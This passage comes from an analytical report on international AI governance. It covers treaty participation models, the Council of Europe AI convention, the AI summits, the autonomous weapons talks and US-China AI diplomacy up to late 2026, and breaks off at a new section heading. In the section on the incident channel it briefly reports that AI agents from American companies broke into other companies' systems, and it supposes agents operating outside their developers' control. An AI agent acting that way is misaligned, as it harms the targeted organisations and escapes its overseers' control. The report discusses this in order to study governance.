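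A treaty with five members is stable. If one left, the other four would each get 8 − 9 = −1 and would give up, so the country that left would lose its gain of 1. But a sixth country has no reason to join, because it gets 10 by staying out and would get only 12 − 9 = 3 by joining. If all 100 countries joined, each would get 200 − 9 = 191.

If each country's restraint instead gives every country a benefit of only 0.1, the treaty needs 90 members to be worthwhile, so a stable treaty can have 90 members. But even if all 100 countries joined, each would gain only 1. In this model, participation is high only when the treaty achieves little.

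Barrett also argued that countries may do better with a shallow treaty that everyone joins than with a deep one that few join. When a country leaves, the others can punish it by relaxing their own restraint, but this hurts them too, so a threat to relax completely may not be believable. A shallow treaty needs only a small punishment, so a large group can sustain it.

The model has no payments or trade penalties and treats all countries alike. Bernauer and colleagues cite work by Michael Gilligan showing that the trade-off disappears if members can set their policies at different levels. The assumption that countries are identical also fits AI poorly, since an agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development. But a country outside an AI agreement would still get a free ride, as in the example, because it would share the reduced risk of a catastrophe while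 its companies kept the business.

### Trade restrictions and certification

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting common standards on civilian AI. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. They compare this to the European Union's AI Act, which keeps AI systems that break its rules out of the European market. They also cite a review which found that treaties have worked better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. The review supports the plan only indirectly, because regulating trade is different from using trade restrictions to regulate AI.

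Trade penalties can change the result in Barrett's example. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 in trade for every member of the treaty. Staying out saves it 7, because it avoids the cost of 9 but gives up the benefit of 2 from its own restraint. With five members the penalty is only 2.5, so it stays out. Once there are 14 members, the penalty is at least 7 and joining is at least as good as staying out, so the treaty either stays small or grows to include everyone.

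For this to work with AI, the certified countries would need markets or supplies that outsiders can't easily replace. The United States and China would probably both have to belong, because an uncertified country could otherwise trade with whichever one stayed out. Members would also have to give up profitable sales, and keep doing so even when an ally broke the rules.

Customs officers would also have to recognize the forbidden goods. They can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they could seldom tell which model helped to write a report or a piece of software. The members of the Montreal Protocol had the same problem with goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronics. They considered banning imports of these goods from non-members but decided in 1993 that a ban wasn't feasible. Restrictions on chips would be easier to apply. *Hardware-Level Governance of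 AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

Even a well-enforced penalty might be too small to move a reluctant state. In Verdier's formula, a country in an intense rivalry has a large *z*, and a loss of trade adds only to *d*. Pakistan built its bomb despite sanctions. If a government thinks that advanced AI will decide its security, losing access to a market may not change its mind. A non-proliferation treaty for chips would also need the leading powers to collude against their own friends. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026) warns that competition among the great powers is now eroding the nuclear version of this collusion.

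### Sharing the benefits of AI

Existing treaties give members practical help. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency supports peaceful nuclear energy, and the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention supports peaceful chemistry. AI treaty proposals include access to models and computing power, and a joint laboratory whose members would share the results. According to Scholefield and colleagues, sharing might appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market. Barrett argued that joint research attracts members only if the treaty keeps the results from outsiders.

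Countries that refuse to sign an agreement are hard to exclude from the benefits of AI, because they can still download open-weight models. Any incentive to sign therefore has to be something they can't download, such as computing power or early access to better systems. It also has to be safe to provide. India used a research reactor supplied by Canada to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974. An AI model that helps with medical research might likewise help someone design a pathogen, although a model that stays on its owner's servers would be easier to withdraw than a reactor.

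In Bernauer and colleagues' data, assistance had its largest effect on the poorest countries, which suggests that shared benefits could bring in many states with little AI industry. Having those states in the agreement would help to stop developers from moving abroad. Shared benefits would do less to persuade the United States or China, which already have what the other states want and would have to pay for most of the sharing.

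### Minimum participation clauses

Under a minimum participation clause, a treaty binds nobody until enough states have ratified it, so a government can ratify without worrying that it will be restraining itself alone. In the example with trade penalties, the treaty was stuck at five members, although it would have kept growing on its own once it reached 14. If the treaty took effect only with 15 members, no country would risk anything by ratifying early, and the penalty would lead the rest to join.

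The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications to take effect, from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world CFC consumption. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including enough industrialized ones to make up 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States repudiated the treaty, the emissions requirement could not be met without Russia, which gave Russia bargaining power. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin publicly connected the two.

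The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests shows how a demanding clause can fail. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years later several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

For AI, a clause that only counted ratifications would be nearly useless, because a hundred countries could ratify without including any that has a frontier developer. The clause could instead name the states that matter, or require ratification by states that together hold a set share of the world's AI chips, if governments could agree on an estimate of who owns them. Either way, the last necessary state would have a formal veto, and the agreement could be no stricter than that state would accept. The threat to abandon the agreement if one state refuses also has to be believable. If the others would go ahead anyway, the reluctant state can wait for them to lower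 the requirement and then stay out.

A treaty that takes effect only after enough states ratify it is also less useful when the technology moves quickly. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, but the emissions it covered changed slowly. An AI limit that took half as long might take effect after developers had already passed it. The first states to ratify could agree to observe the limit in the meantime, but they would then risk restricting themselves while others did not, which the ratification threshold was meant to prevent.

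## Who held back the multilateral talks on AI

By late 2026, governments had finished several rounds of multilateral talks on AI without agreeing to limit the training of frontier models. The resulting texts are all weak, though not always because one state held back the rest. The table compares the main outcomes.

| Forum | Decision rule | Least willing pivotal party | What negotiators dropped | Final text |
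|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Consensus sought; only the 46 members could vote | The United States on companies, the European Union on national security | Automatic coverage of companies; a list of banned practices | A binding treaty, not yet in force |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | The host drafts a text and each state decides whether to sign | None clearly identified | Work on risk thresholds, after the second summit | Voluntary declarations |
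| Autonomous weapons talks, 2026 | Consensus of 128 parties | The United States, Russia and Israel | A mandate to negotiate a binding treaty | Two more years of work on an instrument of undecided legal status |
| Military AI summit, 2026 | Each state decides whether to sign | None; the United States and China stayed out | Nothing clearly identified | Voluntary principles |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025–2026 | Majority vote if consensus fails | None; the United States lost a vote | Nothing clearly identified | An advisory panel and a forum for discussion |

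### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In 2022 it set up a committee to write the first binding treaty on AI. The United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers without a vote. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and hardly addresses the catastrophic risks that worry many AI researchers. But its negotiators argued over whether to bind private companies and whether to cover national security, which are questions a treaty on frontier AI would also raise.

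The committee's chair proposed the first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applied to both public and private actors and excluded only AI for national defense. It also banned some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring that restrict people's access to essential services. Six months later, the *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had no list of banned practices. It still covered companies, but its new chapter on goods and services mostly called on them to comply with human rights law that already applied to them.

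| | June 2022 draft | January 2023 draft | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The same coverage as public bodies | Still covered, with a separate chapter on goods and services | Each state chooses how to deal with them, unless they act for a public authority |
| Bans | A list of prohibited practices | No list, but states must make bans legally possible | No list, but authorities can introduce bans |
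| Security | Excludes national defense | Excludes national defense | Excludes national defense; states need not apply the treaty to national security |
| Ratifications needed | Six, including four Council members | The same | Five, including three Council members |

The chair proposed both early drafts, so they don't show what any government would have signed. Hoxtell (2025), whose account in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* draws partly on interviews, found that serious negotiations began only in spring 2023 because the European Commission had slowed the talks while it waited for a mandate from EU governments. The list of bans had disappeared before then, and it isn't clear who objected to it. Observer states had some influence early on. According to CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*, the American delegation reportedly opposed publishing the first draft, and non-member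 states sat in the drafting group while civil society organizations could not.

The EU wanted the treaty to apply to private companies unless a state opted out, whereas the United States wanted it to exclude them unless a state opted in. American negotiators took this position because Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, so the Biden administration could promise only what existing law allowed. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The talks reached a stalemate in January 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that month that these countries and Israel had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

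The final text largely adopts the American position. Each state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, a state need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare how it will do so. The Commission secured the declaration requirement. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, called the separate treatment of the private sector a "significant loophole".

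Companies did little themselves to hold back the talks. Hoxtell found that their representatives limited their input once they realized that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them. Fewer of them attended the plenary sessions after a July 2023 draft. The American government was already protecting them, so a foreign government that looked only at what companies said in the room might have wrongly concluded that they didn't much mind the treaty.

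Since the United States had no vote, the 46 members could have adopted a stricter text without it. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* explains that they hesitated because the treaty would have had much less reach without the signatures of the United States, Canada and Japan. Germany, France and Spain were among the EU countries that preferred a flexible treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few.

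EU governments also had little to lose from a weak text. Their companies would already have to follow the EU's own AI Act, and complying with it would satisfy the treaty. A strict treaty among Europeans would have required little new of EU members, so they valued it mostly for binding countries outside the EU. The United States was crucial for that purpose, even though it had no vote.

On national security, American officials were the ones who wanted the treaty to cover more, partly so that governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, would have to accept rules for their security services if they joined. But the EU's member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States gave way, so parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests,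 although these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

The less willing side got its way on each question, so the treaty is weak on both. Underdal's law predicts this when different states are the least enthusiastic on different issues. The result fits poorly with the great-power account, because the United States wanted a stricter rule on one of the questions and did not get it.

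The great-power account could still explain this case. By market size, Drezner's preferred measure, the EU is also a great power, and each side may have won on the issue it cared about more. Putnam's argument about domestic approval fits too, since both delegations could truthfully say that domestic politics limited what they could concede, so the case doesn't show which account is right.

#### Signatures and legal force

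Some countries accepted a weaker treaty to keep the United States involved, but the United States may still not join. It signed on September 5, 2024, the first day it could, but Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified, on May 15, 2026.

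The treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member of the Council, and it signed on behalf of its 27 countries, none of which is listed separately. So the three will probably have to come from members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

Until then the treaty isn't in force. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of binding law but so far serves mainly as a signal. A government gains some reputation by signing and postpones the changes to its own laws that ratification might require. Signing still has a small legal effect, because under the general law of treaties a signatory must not defeat the purpose of a treaty it has yet to ratify.

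The treaty also has little depth, meaning that it requires little change from its signatories. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. Norway will apply them to private actors, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". Ratifying the same text would arguably require more change from the United States now than in 2024. The rules for public authorities matched an executive order that the Biden administration had already issued, but Trump has since rescinded it.

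### The AI summits

No government has a veto at the AI summits. The host circulates a declaration, and each other government decides whether to sign it. A reluctant state can weaken the text only if the host wants its signature. Over time, the four declarations have gained signatories and become vaguer about dangerous AI.

| Summit | Signatories | Leading AI countries that did not sign | What the text offers on dangerous AI |
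|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | A warning about catastrophic harm from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, in the ministers' statement | China | A promise to work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations | The United States and the United Kingdom | General principles of safety and trust |
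| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organizations | None | Voluntary cooperation on trustworthy AI, alongside wider access |

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the danger together, but they accepted no duty to limit anything. In Seoul, companies made their own safety commitments, and ministers went a little further than they had at Bletchley. The ministers agreed to work on identifying when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, with proposals to follow at the next summit. China took part in the ministers' session but didn't sign.

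France had other priorities for the Paris summit, including jobs, energy use and access to AI, and the summit's statement set no thresholds. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris against excessive regulation, and the United States refused to sign. The British government also refused but gave almost the opposite reason, that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied.

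If both governments meant what they said, one found the text too strict and the other found the same text too vague. It is also hard to blame either of them for the missing thresholds, because France left thresholds out and still didn't get their signatures. As host, France might have softened the text earlier to try to persuade the Americans, but the simpler explanation is that it wanted a different kind of summit.

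The United States signed again in New Delhi. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, so the declaration probably contained little of it. The declaration concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI, and its initiatives are voluntary. China and the United Kingdom also signed.

The declarations that more countries signed had weaker content on frontier risk. The one small drop in signatures fits this pattern, since the Seoul ministers' text was more specific than Bletchley's, and China signed only the Bletchley text. But four summits are too few to establish a causal link between weaker content and more signatures. Later hosts also invited more countries and chose different subjects, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. None of the declarations contains a real obligation, so they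 only loosely test Bernauer and colleagues' finding that specific obligations deter countries.

The number of signatories can also be misleading. The Paris statement had about twice as many as the Seoul statement, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, signed only the Seoul one. For a limit on frontier training, the Seoul signatories were arguably the more relevant group.

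The summits don't help much in choosing between the two accounts, because a great power was among the reluctant parties each time and no government is known to have offered a binding limit that a reluctant party refused.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons provide better evidence, because many governments have said publicly that they want more than the talks have produced. These weapons select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The convention has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus.

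The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked any move toward binding rules at the December 2021 review conference. Two years later the parties told a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument, without prejudging whether it would be binding. The group finished before its mandate ran out in 2026, and Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements on the night of September 4.

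At the next review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise that gives the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and allows it to recommend the instrument's legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding instrument "is still open".

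#### The same question under majority rule

A few weeks earlier, in October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on the same subject, calling on states to negotiate an instrument. The committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, passed it with 163 votes in favor, up from 156 for a milder resolution the year before.

The timing makes this an unusually close comparison of decision rules. Governments called for negotiations when a majority could decide, but settled for more preparation when any one of them could block the result. The comparison is imperfect because the Assembly has more members than the convention and its resolutions are recommendations. A government also risks little by voting for negotiations in New York, knowing that others can stop them in Geneva.

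Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more concrete. While 163 states voted for the resolution, about 100 backed binding rules at the review conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign for a ban, counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Even by the lowest count, a large group of states would have gone further than the conference did. The complaints about UN consensus on AI lacked evidence of this kind.

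#### Who blocked the binding treaty

News reports put much of the blame on Russia. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to resist stricter limits. Diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Nakamitsu regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.

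Even if Russia had stayed silent, the United States and Israel would still have opposed a binding mandate. Russia can fairly be blamed for the lost meetings, but several countries, two of them great military powers, kept a commitment to a treaty out of the text.

Underdal's law explains why the majority lost, but it explains less well why the result moved at all. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states had called for negotiations on the experts' text by September 2025, and the campaign counted more than 70 by the following August. Under the law, growing enthusiasm among the willing states should make no difference. Yet the 2026 conference agreed to develop an instrument, whereas the 2021 conference had ended without progress. The compromise formula would predict a small shift of this kind.

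Another possible explanation is that the United States and Russia accepted a slightly stronger mandate to keep the subject where they could control it. Without a decision in November, the expert group's mandate would have expired, and frustrated governments might have started negotiations elsewhere. Some observers and former military officers were already urging states to prepare for that. The United States and Russia have a veto inside the convention, but they would have none in a separate process like the one that produced the landmine ban. Nobody has confirmed this motive, but if it is right, Underdal's law could explain the shift, because the reversion point (the outcome without an agreement) had become worse for the least willing states.

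The 100 or so supporters could still legally go ahead alone. They would probably get a stricter text, but it would not bind several of the largest producers of these weapons. LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a binding protocol or would have accepted one. A country in Ukraine's position would presumably find a ban much harder to accept if Russia stayed outside. The fact that the supporters are still waiting therefore suggests that many of them consider the major military powers' participation crucial, although they may just not be ready to give up on the convention.

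### Texts that went ahead without the United States

In two other forums in February 2026, the United States refused to support a text and most other governments went ahead anyway.

The first was the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in A Coruña, Spain. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed a general call to action at the first REAIM summit in 2023. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The declaration sets out 20 voluntary principles, such as clear chains of command and human responsibility for weapons that use AI.

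Here the number of signatures fell as the text became more specific, the reverse of what happened at the general AI summits. The countries that signed evidently didn't consider the two superpowers' participation essential. They could take that view because the principles aren't binding, so a government can promise to keep humans responsible for its weapons without giving up a weapon that China has.

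The other case was in the UN General Assembly, which agreed without a vote in August 2025 to create a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarizes research on the risks and benefits of AI but doesn't prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military uses. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the United States objected that the panel was an overreach and lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it.

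The United States strongly objected to the UN panel but couldn't stop its creation. This contradicts only the crudest form of the great-power account. The panel can't inspect an American data center or delay a model, so the United States could lose the vote and carry on as before. A vote on a measure that required American cooperation would test that account better, but the General Assembly can't impose such a requirement.

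None of these talks includes the most useful kind of case, a weaker state holding out against great powers that agree with each other. Any of the 128 parties to the weapons convention could have blocked the November compromise, but the opponents that attracted attention were major arms producers. Small states may have been afraid to object alone, as the great-power account would suggest. They may also have had no objections, or have been happy to let the United States and Russia object for them.

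## What the United States and China have been willing to agree

A limit on frontier training would need both the United States and China, but it could work without most other UN members. The two governments have discussed AI directly since 2024. They have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about serious incidents and, according to American officials, to compare how they test models and keep humans involved in major military decisions. Nothing they have announced limits what either country's developers may build.

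### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. It required no change from the United States, which had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022. An American official had publicly urged China to match that promise, and China appears to have given up little by doing so.

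Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's account of the summit explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

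Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session of talks on AI in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Days later, Xi visited Washington, and the White House published a fact sheet on the results. According to the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

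The two governments described these terms differently. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. In its statement, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported it, China said only that it respected the American choice of words. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, kept calling the forum the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). He also wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI, which the Trump administration opposes.

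The American wording moved closer to China's on another phrase. After the May summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". The September fact sheet changed this to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the phrase Xi used in Washington. Both sides made small concessions on wording.

Trump and Xi were further apart in tone. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Trump repeatedly dismissed fears about AI, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that he intended to keep it ahead.

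### The Shenzhen meeting

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech in New York on November 10, said he expected the next summit to lead to an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would modestly extend the September terms, which covered general discussion and warnings about incidents. But comparing methods doesn't oblige anyone to test a model or to withhold one that fails. Bessent added that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

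Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in several ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

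These versions cover very different things. A drone that chose its own target would break a rule covering any military decision, but probably not one covering the launch of major operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, so there is no text to settle which version the leaders meant.

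Xi's published remarks were more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that he called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". These remarks are consistent with Bessent's account but don't confirm it.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details about their contents or when the two sides would negotiate them. VOA reports that Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are consistent if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal between two governments.

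At the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, which ended the same week, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It evidently preferred an unwritten understanding about major operations to a legal rule about weapons.

The two sides set the next session of the dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published a result. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

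### How strict the terms are

| Item | What it asks of each side | Public record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Keep the decision to use them under human control | Both governments' accounts | No definition of control |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Meet and exchange views | American fact sheet, Chinese officials' remarks | No duty beyond attending |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warn the other side of serious incidents | American fact sheet, Chinese media | No public definition of an incident |
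| Testing practices, November 2026 | Compare ways of testing models before release | Bessent's speech | No duty to test |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Keep humans involved, at least in major operations | Bessent's interview | No written text |
| Joint guardrails, November 2026 | Not stated | Trump's press conference | No content yet |

None of these items is a treaty, and none has a published verification method, penalty or exit clause. The two on weapons restrict how governments use AI, so a developer could train a model of any size without violating them.

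They probably also have little depth. A 2023 Pentagon directive already required autonomous weapons to allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Few generals in either country would want a computer to start a major operation by itself, so the Shenzhen understanding may not require either military to change what it does.

Involving a human may also achieve less than it seems to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. An officer who approved every recommendation in seconds would still satisfy Bessent's wording.

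The incident channel could be useful despite its weak form. In 2026, AI agents from American companies broke into other companies' systems. If agents like these broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

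Earlier agreements were more precise. A 1971 agreement, for example, required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI channel would need a similar rule for when to notify, such as when an agent is operating outside its developer's control on foreign networks. Even then, a government might hesitate to report an incident that revealed a weakness in its best models. The other government might also not answer. China declined a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

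### What two vetoes can show

Because each country can veto an agreement, Underdal's law and the great-power account both predict weak terms if either is reluctant. Their predictions differ when only the more willing country becomes more concerned. Suppose two states have equal power and care equally about AI, but one prefers a strictness of 2 and the other prefers 6. The first would sign nothing above 4, and the compromise formula also gives 4. If an accident makes the second state care twice as much, the formula gives about 4.7, while Underdal's law still allows no more than 4.

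The changes between September and November don't provide this test. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September but announced some in November. KJZZ connects the timing to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. If the United States was the less willing side and its concern rose, its ceiling rose too, so both accounts predict stricter terms. Xi spoke of human control on both occasions, so there is no obvious change in China's concern to compare.

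The United States may not have been the less willing side. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), an analysis published by bdnews24, the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen argues that Beijing's goal was to keep "dragging things out" and talking. If he is right, China may be content with a dialogue that never produces obligations. Settling which side was less willing would require a specific proposal that one government made and the other refused, and neither government appears to have published one.

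### Trade and chip controls

The same two officials, Bessent and He, lead both the trade talks and the AI talks, so the two governments could easily exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other. The September fact sheet listed the AI dialogue alongside tariff relief on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal.

The two governments seem to have kept the most sensitive subjects out of their bargaining. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that they excluded advanced chips, AI and export controls by limiting their new Board of Trade to "non-sensitive goods".

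The days around the Shenzhen meeting fit that description. On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. So Bessent's department helped tighten controls on Chinese AI while he was negotiating with China about AI safety.

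China objected to the rule without breaking off the talks. A few days before the rule, a China Daily editorial accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks. He may have seen no point in refusing terms that required so little of China. A demand to limit training would give China a much stronger reason to ask for chips in return.

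The United States could offer chips in exchange for such a limit. Underdal would call this a side payment that raised China's ceiling, while in the great-power account the chips would be leverage. But the chips now on offer may not be worth much to China. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced AI chip China could buy under license, and that China was ordering few while it developed its own. Trump said he wanted to sell only older chips and would accept selling none. More advanced chips would be a better inducement, but they would also give China the computing power the agreement was meant to limit.

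Threatening tighter controls has a similar drawback. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further controls to push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, each new control leaves the United States with less to threaten or offer later. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, which would give the United States more time to use this leverage.

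### Arguments over going further

American officials argue that leading in AI protects the country. Bessent said that staying ahead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins". Writers including McBride and Thierer (2025) also prefer American leadership to treaties. The case for leadership is that the country with the best models can find and repair weaknesses before its rivals exploit them, and can shape the standards that others adopt. Under a treaty, the United States could lose that advantage if China cheated undetected.

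This argument applies best to threats from a rival. A lead doesn't protect the United States from accidents with its own models, and the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were American. Racing to stay ahead may make such accidents more likely. It also gives China a reason to race, because an American lead will worry Beijing.

Chinese officials have publicly objected to chip controls. They have not publicly objected to a joint slowdown, but neither government seems to have formally proposed one. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative suggests how they might respond, since it claims an equal right for all countries to develop AI and opposes barriers that hold others back. A freeze at today's capabilities would keep China in second place, so its government could sincerely support human control of AI and still reject a cap. Trump's claim that China wants the United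 States to stop is consistent with this, because China would gain most from a pause that applied only to the United States.

Others think the two countries share enough interests to cooperate despite the race. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives even someone who mainly wants the United States to win a reason to support talks. Bessent has suggested that later sessions could cover responses to AI agents that no one can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

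Neither government would gain if a terrorist group acquired a new pathogen, and preventing that need not change which country leads. But great powers have usually found it easiest to accept restrictions that keep dangerous capabilities from others, so an agreement of this kind would not show that the two countries were ready to limit themselves. Controlling their own AI agents would be a harder test of that, since it might require both countries to delay useful products.

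The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin on November 24 that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared testing requirement would go beyond exchanging best practices because it would bind companies, and each government could enforce it at home. The Chinese economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. A testing requirement would suit that aim because American companies could test one model while training the next.

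## How fear of catastrophe and gaps in capability change what rivals accept

A government that mainly fears losing the race to build advanced AI will probably refuse any limit that might help its rival, but it may accept one if it also fears that the race will end in catastrophe. Economists and political scientists have used game theory to study how rivals choose between these two dangers. Their models use invented numbers, so they can't predict what the United States and China would sign, but they can show which changes would make a government more or less willing to sign.

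### Danger, closeness and information

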